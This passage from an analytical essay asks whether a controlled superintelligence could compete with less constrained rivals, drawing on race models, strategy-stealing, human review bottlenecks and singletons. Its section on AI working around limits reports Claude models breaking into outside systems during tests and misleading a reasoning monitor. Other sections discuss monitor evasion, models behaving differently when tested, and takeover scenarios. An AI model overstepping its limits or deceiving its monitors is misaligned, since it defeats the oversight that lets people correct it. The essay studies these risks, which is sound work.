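| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

Adding teams can reduce the danger when each team knows only its own capability, because only weak teams take large risks and a large group is unlikely to consist entirely of weak teams. With a hostility of 0.5 and µ increased to 6, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from about 2 percent to 0.5 percent.

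In every row of the table, the race is safest when teams don't know the capabilities. When they know all of them, a leader with a close rival has to cut safety to stay ahead. The leader chooses a safety level of s = Δ/e, where Δ is its lead in capability over the second team and e is the hostility between teams. If the lead is 0.3 and hostility is 0.5, the leader sets its safety at 0.6. To win, the second team would have to cut its own safety to 0.3, which would give it a 30 percent chance of an outcome it values at 1. If it lets the leader win, it gets a 60 percent chance of an outcome it values at 0.5. Both options are worth 0.3, so the second team gains nothing by racing harder.

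A leader can keep both complete safety and first place only if its lead is at least as large as its rival's hostility. With a lead of 0.3 and a hostility of 0.5, a leader that insisted on complete safety would lose to a second team with a safety level just under 0.7. The chance of disaster would then be about 30 percent, compared with 40 percent if the leader had competed, because the second team doesn't need to cut safety as far to beat a rival that refuses to race. This result depends on there being only two teams. Several closely matched, careless teams would push one another's safety down, which is nearer to the situation Anthropic described when it dropped its pledge to pause.

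The model also leaves out some ways a race could go better or worse. In it, no team can stop short of building the AI, and every team judges the danger correctly. A team that underestimates the danger would cut safety further than these formulas predict.

### Sharing information in order to slow down

In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's record of pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text after its first stage of training. Kaplan (2026) explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that Pachocki proposed common limits for developers, based partly on this measure. Each developer would commit not to cross a limit until it was good enough at understanding and monitoring its AI. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published Anthropic's figures on December 4.

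In the race model, publishing such figures can be dangerous, since developers that discover they are close together may cut safety to get ahead. But Armstrong and colleagues assume that each team acts only in its own interest. They note that secrecy makes trust harder to build, and that an agreement could let the teams choose more safety than they would alone. Publishing the figures is more likely to help if developers agree on limits at the same time. A limit on pretraining loss would not cover reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, so a developer could stay within the limit while making its models much more capable.

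### When safer technology encourages a rival to use it

Better safety methods for AI can make a cautious rival bolder, as locks on nuclear weapons can. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, examine when states deploy a technology before learning how to minimize its risks. In their model, a state that is behind does not use the risky technology until it catches up, if the two rivals are only moderately hostile or the laggard is not very capable. If hostility is high and the laggard is capable, it may not wait, which makes the situation more dangerous.

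This reasoning also applies to improvements in safety. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a state would gain 10 units from deploying a new military AI and lose 100 in a disaster. It will deploy the AI only if the chance of disaster is below 10 percent. At 20 percent it waits, so it creates no risk. If researchers then lower the chance to 8 percent, the state deploys the AI and the risk rises from zero to 8 percent. Lowering the chance to 1 percent would still leave more risk than waiting did, though the state would also gain the AI's benefits.

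A more hostile state might gain 30 units from the same AI, because it badly wants to weaken its rival. It would deploy the AI even at a 20 percent chance of disaster, so lowering that chance to 8 percent cuts the risk by more than half. Sharing a safety method with a rival is therefore most useful when the rival would deploy the AI anyway, and riskiest when only the danger is stopping it.

### The strategy-stealing assumption

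The race model assumes that every team can trade safety for speed, which gives careless teams an advantage. In *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019), Paul Christiano sets out the conditions under which careful people would not fall behind. The assumption is that for any strategy an uncontrolled AI could use to gain influence over the long-run future, a group of humans with similar resources could use a comparable strategy and gain about as much. The humans would need controlled AI of similar ability to carry it out. The name comes from a game theory argument about games such as Hex, where an extra move never hurts. If the second player had a winning strategy, the first player could use it instead.

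Christiano limits the claim to flexible influence, such as money, computers or political power, which people can later use for whatever they decide they want. Suppose humans control 99 percent of the world's resources and an uncontrolled AI controls 1 percent. The humans could divide into 99 groups, each with as many resources as the AI, and each group could copy the AI's strategy. If the groups do as well on average as the AI, humans keep 99 percent of the resources.

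This amounts to assuming that both sides grow at the same rate. If the humans doubled their resources every 12 months and the AI every 10, the human share would fall from 99 percent to 50 percent in about 33 years.

Christiano did not expect the assumption to hold in every case. It fails if people cannot build controlled AI that plans as well as the uncontrolled kind, because they could not then copy its best strategies. It can also fail because human bodies are fragile. An AI that runs on many computers could threaten to release a deadly virus, and people could not make an equally effective threat in return.

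People may also care less than an AI about the distant future and spend more of their resources on living well now. Christiano thought this might give the AI a one-time advantage without changing the rest of the contest. In the discussion after the essay, he added that some people may hand their resources to an uncontrolled AI because it seems like a good idea at the time.

Wei Dai, a computer scientist who debated the essay with Christiano, replied that even a one-time advantage could deprive people of much of the future's potential value. Dai's main objection was to controlled AI itself. He argued that an AI that defers to its user's immediate wishes will also defer to the user's mistakes, which a rival AI can exploit. The user may also fail to understand a subtle strategy, and so never approve copying it.

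Christiano answered that the user's wish could be broader than starting a car company. The user might want to make money and keep control of it, and the AI could then use everything it knew to choose a plan. Dai suspected that Christiano was using a narrow idea of the user's wishes to argue that the AI was safe and a much broader one to argue that it could compete.

Their disagreement depends largely on what human approval requires. If a person must understand a plan before the AI carries it out, the plan can't be more complicated than that person can follow. If the person only has to run a reliable check, with other AI systems doing much of the work, the plan can be far more complicated, but the person has to trust the check.

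In his July 2025 talk *Can goodness compete?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith asked whether good values would still be a disadvantage if people had solved the technical problem of controlling AI. Someone who refuses to lie or steal can copy fewer strategies. People also have to spend resources on protecting human bodies and keeping their values from changing, and cautious people may lose time on questions that a reckless rival ignores.

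Agreements can solve only some of these problems. Two rivals wasting resources on an arms race would both do better by agreeing to stop. Carlsmith contrasts this case with an imagined rival that, like a swarm of locusts, wants only to grow and consume as fast as possible. Such a rival has no reason to agree to slow down. It might burn up an entire galaxy to reach the next one 1 percent sooner.

Carlsmith concludes in a talk that the best futures would probably require some limits on competition, although the power to impose them could lead to tyranny or stagnation. A reader of the talk thought such limits less necessary. If defending territory in space is easier than attacking it, a fast-growing rival could not take what others already hold. The reader thought this about 80 percent likely and estimated that letting such rivals compete freely would lose around 20 percent of the future's value.

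Nobody can test claims about war between galaxies, but on Earth, attack sometimes takes far fewer resources than defense, and then copying a rival's strategy gives little protection. If a group with 1 percent of the world's resources can start a pandemic, being able to start one too does not make the holders of the other 99 percent safer.

### When human review becomes the slowest step

People at AI companies already face a practical version of Dai's objection when they have to approve work they did not do. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, Anthropic estimated that its Claude models led 26 percent of its AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 percent in February.

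Those estimates rest on ratings by Anthropic's own models. Some outside evidence comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models and spent 11 weeks examining the company's data. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at roughly twice its earlier pace on well-defined tasks, and tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration to AI. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on the analysis, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

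Competition seems to have kept the pace high. Chan and Huamani (2026) point out in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that while METR was carrying out its assessment, Anthropic's chief executive called on the industry to slow down.

When one part of a process speeds up, the other parts limit how fast the whole can go, which computer scientists call Amdahl's law. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reported in June that Claude was producing code so quickly that human review had become the constraint. Review affects the company's overall progress less as long as people still do most of the other work.

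An example with invented numbers shows when that changes. Suppose a research project would take people 100 days without AI. AI does its share of the work almost instantly, but people then have to check that share, which takes a tenth as long as doing it themselves would have. The less constrained rival skips the check.

| Share of the work that AI leads | Time with human review | Time without review | How many times longer review makes the project |
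|---|---|---|---|
| 26% | 76.6 days | 74 days | 1.04 |
| 50% | 55 days | 50 days | 1.1 |
| 90% | 19 days | 10 days | 1.9 |
| 99% | 10.9 days | 1 day | 10.9 |

If AI leads 26 percent of the work and checking takes a tenth as long as doing it, review lengthens the project by less than 4 percent. Review becomes the largest use of people's time once AI leads about 91 percent of the work, or about 77 percent if checking takes three tenths as long as doing the work.

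Anthropic's two estimates are too few to reliably forecast when its share of AI-led work might reach 91 percent. If the share kept rising by about 25 percentage points every six months, it would reach that level around the end of 2027. But the ratio of AI-led to human-led work grew at least 35-fold between February and August, and if that pace continued, the share would pass 91 percent around February 2027. Companies probably automate the easiest work first, so progress may slow later. However, METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reads the findings as suggesting that AI could be fully improving itself in less than a year.

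Skipping review would speed up a rival's overall progress by less than the table suggests, because AI research also needs computing power, and experiments take time to run. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Redwood Research guesses that people would have to work about five times as fast to double overall progress. It puts the figure implied by AI Futures Project's forecasting model at around eight times, while Anthropic's own estimate implied something like 40 times.

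These guesses allow a rough conversion from working speed to overall progress, if each further doubling of speed raises progress by the same percentage. When AI leads 90 percent of the work, the rival that skips review works about twice as fast but progresses about 14 to 35 percent faster. That range includes the earlier example, in which the rival doubled its resources every 10 months instead of every 12 and so grew 20 percent faster. When AI leads 99 percent of the work, the rival would progress 1.6 to 2.8 times as fast. If it doubled its resources every 10 months, the constrained developer would need 16 to 28 months to double its own, and the constrained developer's share would fall to a third in at most about two years instead of five.

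The constrained developer could reduce this loss by reviewing less. People might check only the riskiest tenth of the work and let other AI systems screen the rest, but a dangerous change could then get through if those systems missed it or deliberately hid it. Review may also slow down as AI work gets harder for people to follow.

The rival also takes a risk by skipping review. A flaw in one model can carry over into the next model it designs, and the rival may have to throw away months of work when it finds the problem. If it never finds it, the rival may lose control of its own AI. Kaplan writes that uncertainty about alignment is a reason not to let AI improve itself without human oversight. If only one developer follows this advice, its disadvantage will grow as AI leads more of the work.

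## Where the comparison with superintelligence holds and where it fails

Aircraft makers, drug companies and the American nuclear forces accepted lasting disadvantages for the sake of safety, but other factors usually kept those disadvantages from deciding who won. Those factors might not protect a controlled superintelligence.

### Seven conditions behind the successes

Seven conditions separate most of the cases that went well from those that went badly.

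| Condition | Historical case | Verdict for a controlled superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Someone can bind rivals or shut them out | Aircraft certification kept unapproved airliners out of the market | Fails between states for now. A government can bind companies on its own territory, but a foreign rival can gain power without entering that market. |
| The safeguard leaves performance intact | A nuclear weapon with a coded lock could destroy the same target | Partly holds. Obedience makes an AI more useful, but human review slows it down. |
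| Failures are limited and teach lessons | Investigators learned from airliner crashes, and manufacturers corrected the faults | Holds for AI accidents so far. Fails for a loss of control that nobody can reverse. |
| The party at fault bears enough of the loss | Chemical companies in Responsible Care had fewer accidents but polluted more | Fails for the worst disasters, which would cost far more than any owner could pay. |
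| Others can detect cheating | Inspectors and satellites could check the ban on intermediate-range missiles | Partly holds. Large computing centers are hard to hide, but the programs they run are not. |
| A party that falls behind can catch up | Waymo overtook Cruise, which had expanded quickly | Disputed. It fails if the first superintelligence lets its owner stop everyone else. |
| The constrained thing does not work against its constraint | A drug cannot behave better because it is in a trial | Already fails in some tests of AI agents. |

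A constraint can succeed without meeting all seven. The coded locks on American nuclear weapons did not bind the Soviet Union, but they barely affected the weapons' performance. Seat belts made cars more expensive, but Congress required every carmaker to install them. If a constraint is burdensome and rivals can escape it, the cautious party may still win if careless rivals have accidents and suffer the consequences before their lead becomes permanent. None of this helps if the constraint doesn't restrain the machine.

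The threat of losing market access would not restrain a government that builds AI for its own armed forces, and an AI that has escaped human control doesn't need a license. Both would be like the owners of tankers in Russia's shadow fleet, who have little to lose from a European ban.

The worst AI failures could also be far larger than a plane crash. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) describes several ways in which AI could kill at least 100 million people or do comparable harm. AI systems with the wrong goals might take over, a small group might use obedient AI to seize power, or people might gradually hand over so many decisions that they could no longer take them back. The paper adds that such disasters could happen long after the first AGI, an AI at least as capable as the best humans in every field of thought. The burden of preventing them would therefore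 continue after the first safe system was built.

### An AI that works around its limits

A lock on a bomb has to withstand thieves and mutinous soldiers, but the bomb doesn't help them. An AI agent searches for ways to complete its task. If a limit blocks the task, the agent may get around it as it would any other obstacle, even if it has no desire for freedom.

In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models broke into outside computer systems during tests of hacking ability. The models were told they had no internet access, but a faulty setup had left them connected. Anthropic found that the models tended to explain away evidence that the outside systems were real and were willing to take harmful steps to finish the exercise. It classed both as misalignment, meaning behavior that departs from what the developers intended.

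Anthropic found no sign that the models had hidden their actions, coordinated with other AI systems or pursued goals beyond the exercise. The incidents are therefore poor evidence that today's AI secretly seeks power, but they show that an AI can break through a limit merely because it is trying to complete its task.

Anthropic believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the test systems had been isolated from the internet as planned. Filters like those on its public models would have blocked the three incidents it studied most closely. But a monitor that reads a model's written reasoning would have missed the most serious one, because the model wrote that its surroundings were simulated and the monitor treated that as true.

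A monitor offers less protection when it makes the same mistakes as the agent it checks. In a hypothetical case, suppose a developer's agents carry out 10 million tasks a month and take a forbidden shortcut in one of every 100,000, or 100 times a month. A monitor that catches 99 percent of these shortcuts misses one. If the agents' reasoning misleads the monitor half the time, it misses 50. A second monitor that relies on the same reasoning would add little protection. Cutting off the agents' internet access would help more, because it does not depend on anyone judging their reasoning correctly.

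It is also hard to test an AI that may act differently when it believes it is being tested. When Anthropic re-created one incident, newer models took harmful steps less often than the model involved, and only after correctly stating that the setting was simulated. Anthropic is cautious about how far this result applies to real situations. A superintelligence might be better than its testers at distinguishing tests from real situations, in which case even a long record of good test results would be weak evidence of safety.

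These incidents were also the kind of failure that aviation learned from. The damage was limited, and Anthropic responded by adding tests and monitors. Developers can keep learning this way only while they can still stop a model that misbehaves.

### A lead that a rival cannot recover from

Airbus delivered more than twice as many airliners as Boeing in 2019, but this gave Airbus no power to close Boeing's factories. Boeing could correct its software and resume deliveries. A state that falls behind in AI may not be able to recover if its rival gains a decisive strategic advantage, which Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, following Bostrom, define as a lead large enough "to achieve complete world domination".

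*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) collects arguments that AI could provide such a lead. AI might design new weapons of mass destruction or carry out cyberattacks that prevent an enemy from retaliating. The former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argues that a lead of only a few months could be decisive, because AI might go from roughly human level to far beyond it in that time. Past a certain point, the leader might be able to keep or widen its lead indefinitely.

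There are some reasons to doubt that an early lead in AI would bring lasting power. *Most Technologies Aren't Races* points out that early leads in cars and computers made some companies rich but did not change the overall balance of power, and all developed countries now have both. It notes that the most consequential races were for particular military technologies during wars. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that AI spreads through several channels, so a temporary lead is unlikely to become permanent.

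Even an important military lead may not last. The United States had the only atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949 but did not stop the Soviet Union from building its own. Soviet spies had obtained secrets from the Manhattan Project, the American wartime bomb program. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* reports the philosopher Toby Ord's conclusion that AI projects with similar security would also leak their key ideas, leaving rivals close behind. A narrow lead would make the leader less likely to dominate, but would also leave it little time to work on safety.

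A lead is decisive if the leader can use it to stop its rival from catching up. Suppose a country is six months ahead. If it needs two years to build weapons that would give it control, the rival can start on the same weapons six months later and have them soon after the leader does. If the leader can disable the rival's computing centers within six months, the rival may never catch up. Software attacks could therefore make a short lead dangerous even if factories and armies change slowly. The leader would also have to be willing to attack, and in the 1940s the United States was unwilling to attack the Soviet Union.

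Some people conclude that a state should drop its safety constraints and race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum illustrate this view with a game in which two states can race or hold back. If both hold back, each gets 3 points, and if both race, each gets 2. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Each state does better by racing whatever the other does, even though both would do better if neither raced than if both did.

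They reply that racing also makes accidents, war and misuse more likely, so its rewards are smaller than in the game. Suppose, using invented numbers, that these dangers reduce a lone racer's score from 4 to 2 and each state's score when both race from 2 to 1. Each state then does better by holding back unless the other is more than 50 percent likely to race, so both have a reason to build trust. But a state that considers the dangers exaggerated will still think it is playing the first game.

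Racing for a decisive advantage can also provoke an attack. According to *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), other governments may fear that the leader would use its AI to threaten their countries' survival, and might risk nuclear war to prevent it. Making the AI more controllable would not remove this fear, because an AI that reliably follows orders is a more reliable weapon.

### Ways the controlled side could keep its position

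A rival with fewer safety constraints may have trouble using its own AI. An agent that ignores instructions, as GPT-6.1 Astra did in OpenAI's tests, is a poor product as well as a dangerous one. A government that wants AI to run its economy or plan a war also needs the AI to follow instructions. If the work that makes an AI controllable also makes it useful, a rival that skips that work will have a worse system.

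This reply applies best to failures that owners notice. An AI could follow instructions in nearly every case, and so be extremely useful, but be dangerous in a rare situation that its owner never tests. Making it safe in that situation would cost money and bring no visible gain. The reply also assumes that the rival is a person or organization that wants control. An AI that had escaped its owner would not need to be useful to anyone.

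The more careful developers might hold most of the world's computing power. Suppose they have 90 units and a careless rival has 10. If they use a fifth of their computing power for safety, they still have 72 units for everything else, more than seven times the rival's total.

But if the 90 units belong to nine equal, competing companies, each has 8 left after safety work, and the careless rival is ahead of each of them. A majority of computing power protects the careful companies only if they pool their resources or defend one another. The careful companies can also lose this advantage if the rival grows faster for long enough or steals a finished model, since copying a model takes far less computing power than training one.

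The careful side has more time if AI takes decades to change the balance of power. A state could then fall a year behind, see what went wrong in the leading country and copy what worked.

### AI as normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI will change society gradually. They compare it to electricity and the internet, which also transformed society. In their view, AI is a tool that people can keep under control without drastic new policies, and most of its economic effects will take decades. They reject the idea of a sudden leap in ability and consider superintelligence, as people usually describe it, incoherent.

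Narayanan and Kapoor explain their reasoning in a later essay, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*. An AI affects the world only after somebody builds it into a product, people learn to use it and organizations change how they work. Improving the AI does not automatically remove these obstacles. American air traffic control, for example, still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology, although the problems this causes are obvious. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore doubt that self-improving AI would lead to superintelligence. They also think people can control an AI without first giving it the right goals, and that doing so isn't especially hard.

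The 2026 incidents at Anthropic give some support to both sides on control. Correct isolation would probably have stopped the models whatever their aims, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect. But the people who set it up made a mistake that went unnoticed for months. A control method that works when people apply it properly may still fail if a single lapse is enough to cause a disaster.

AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that expects much faster change, replies that the most aggressive users of AI will set the pace. Hospitals have been slow to adopt AI systems for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. Yet a study the group cites found that 76 percent of doctors were using ChatGPT to help with clinical decisions, often without waiting for their institutions. The group thinks the users who matter most are AI companies, governments and armed forces. AI companies face few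 regulations when they use AI in their own research, so delays at hospitals would not slow them down.

The two sides also disagree about whether AI will always need so much data and real-world experience to learn. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that developing self-driving cars took more than two decades, partly because safety concerns limited how quickly developers could test them on roads. The AI Futures Project answers that teenagers learn to drive in a few months of occasional practice, so the delay may reflect how inefficiently today's AI learns. If AI learned as efficiently as people do, limits on real-world testing would slow its development less, but testing a drug's long-term effects or building a factory would still take time.

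Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (November 2026) restated the position in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* while launching a research organization. They call AI transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly, but they still expect it to affect society only as fast as people and organizations change. They now take seriously the possibility of AI automating AI research, and measuring such automation is one of their main projects. They also want resilience, society's ability to withstand and recover from harm, to become central to managing AI risks.

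They see AI's results on open-ended work falling further behind its results on tasks with easily checked answers. When they first tested whether AI agents could do open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the agents' papers. Anthropic's estimate that Claude led 26 percent of its research and development in August does not necessarily conflict with this, because much of a company's research consists of coding and experiments with measurable results. But self-improvement might speed up considerably before AI could write a good research paper unaided.

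Narayanan and Kapoor make a strong case about the economy as a whole, but a contest between a controlled superintelligence and its rivals could depend on the few organizations that move fastest, including the armed forces, which their original essay left out. In a May 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they acknowledge that an attacker can do harm without slow organizational change. For that danger, they instead argue that society can strengthen its defenses. If they are right about the economy but wrong about defense, a small group could gain a decisive military advantage while most people's work changed slowly.

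### Whether lasting control needs a singleton

A controlled superintelligence can stay under human control indefinitely only if no less constrained rival is ever able to overpower it. A singleton, a single authority that no rival can overturn, would meet this requirement by definition. Three other arrangements might stop rivals from overpowering it without putting one authority in charge of everything.

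| Arrangement | What those running it must detect | What they must prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Singleton | Any group or AI that could become strong enough to challenge it | The rise of a rival, and abuse by the singleton's own rulers |
| Control of the chip supply | Smuggled chips, hidden computing centers and customers who rent computers under false names | Excluded groups gathering enough computing power for a dangerous AI |
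| Verified agreement among a few states | Secret projects, and forbidden uses of permitted computers | A member breaking out before the others can respond |
| Large lead combined with defense | How close rivals are, and attacks in progress | Theft of the leader's models, and any attack it could not recover from |

A singleton is a broader idea than a world government. Bostrom writes that one could be a moral code whose followers favor one another, which would give everyone else a selfish reason to adopt it. A singleton could also do little except guarantee security, leaving countries and people to live in very different ways. An agreement among states might count too, if it always stopped dangerous rivals and no member could overturn it. The practical question is therefore how much power over rivals is needed, and who would hold it.

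Controlling chips is attractive because only a few companies can make the most advanced ones. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* compares this with controlling uranium, but notes that chips are harder to detect because they are not radioactive, and that anyone who obtains a trained model can copy it, which has no close parallel with a bomb.

Inspectors may also have to look for smaller amounts of computing power over time. Suppose a dangerous AI needs 800,000 chips today and developers halve the number needed every year. In three years 100,000 chips would be enough, so a hidden data center of that size, harmless today, could become a threat without adding any chips.

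Many current rules also measure only the computing power used to train a model. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) explains that a model can make up for less training by computing more when in use, for example by trying many answers. The European Union applies extra rules to models trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations. In Ansari's illustration, an ability that would otherwise take 10²⁶ training calculations might need only 10²⁴ with this method, which would put the model at a tenth of the EU threshold instead of ten times it.

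Ansari rated 20 ways to monitor, verify or restrict AI while people are using it. At least the basic technology for 15 of them is already in commercial use, but Ansari judged none adequate against a highly capable state that runs the AI itself. A less constrained rival is most likely to be such a state, since a state can control the computers, the software and the inspectors' access. The ratings are one researcher's judgment, and a second rater who checked seven of them agreed on five.

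In their May essay, Kapoor and Narayanan estimate that restrictions on chips and models can delay the spread of dangerous abilities by a few months at most, because freely downloadable models are only months behind the best ones. They call relying on these restrictions brittle, because one technical breakthrough could remove the single chokepoint it depends on. A few months could still help if defenders use them to fix their software, as Anthropic intended with Mythos Preview.

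A verified agreement would bind the states most able to build a superintelligence. Anthropic supports slowing AI development through a coordinated and verifiable agreement, partly because it does not yet know how to predict a model's real-world behavior from tests. Software would be the hardest thing to inspect. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* cites work by Mauricio Baker suggesting that inspectors could make verification no harder than problems nuclear arms control has handled before, if they focus on chips and develop the methods in advance.

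Timing may be as hard as verification. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have given an international body control of dangerous nuclear work. The Soviet Union rejected it. According to one of the studies that review discusses, Soviet leaders thought the plan would lock in American dominance, and the later treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons became possible only once both superpowers were vulnerable. If AI follows the same pattern, states will agree only when neither has a large lead. But in the race model by Armstrong and colleagues, the leader has the strongest incentive to cut safety when a rival is close behind.

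States might enforce limits without a treaty by threatening to sabotage any project that came close to superintelligence. *Superintelligence Strategy* calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War idea that neither side would start a nuclear war it could not survive. The threat works only if a state can detect the project in time and damage it without starting a larger war. The threat would also apply to careful projects as much as careless ones, unless a developer could prove that its project was careful.

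Combining a large lead with strong defense requires the least from other countries. The leader would not have to find every rival, because defenses such as secure software, screening of orders for synthetic DNA and plans for rapid recovery work no matter who attacks. Kapoor and Narayanan note that the internet survived waves of computer worms mainly through better software and faster repairs, without governments restricting access to computers.

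Defense is much harder if one successful attack is enough to cause a catastrophe. If defenders have a 99 percent chance of stopping each serious attack and face 100 of them, they have about a 37 percent chance of stopping them all. Those odds may be acceptable for attacks that shut down a power company for a day, but not for engineered pandemics. The leader would also have to keep its lead while safety constraints slow its growth.

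Control for a few decades would not require a singleton if advantages come slowly, states can detect large projects, and defenders can recover from attacks. Indefinite control is much more demanding. If even a small, hidden group could eventually build something that overpowers everyone else, somebody would need the power to find and stop every such group, which would be very close to a singleton's power.

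### The danger of concentrated power

Bostrom, who thinks it more likely than not that a singleton will eventually form, describes its main danger as having "all the eggs in one basket". When a country is badly governed today, its people can leave, other countries can overtake it, and reformers can point to places that do better. None of this would be possible if one authority ruled everywhere. That authority might also be able to use advanced surveillance to suppress opposition permanently.

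The other arrangements also concentrate power, though less completely. Kapoor and Narayanan warn that effective limits on the spread of AI could require government licenses for new models and restrictions on publishing research. They expect later technologies to bring similar demands, so these emergency powers might never end. Countries barred from buying chips would also have reason to doubt that the purpose was safety, just as Soviet leaders distrusted the Baruch Plan.

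Better control of a superintelligence can make this danger worse. The locks on nuclear weapons gave presidents more power over their generals, but a president still needed officers and crews to carry out an attack, and those people could refuse. A superintelligence that obeyed every order could do their work itself, so whoever controlled it would need far fewer people to cooperate.
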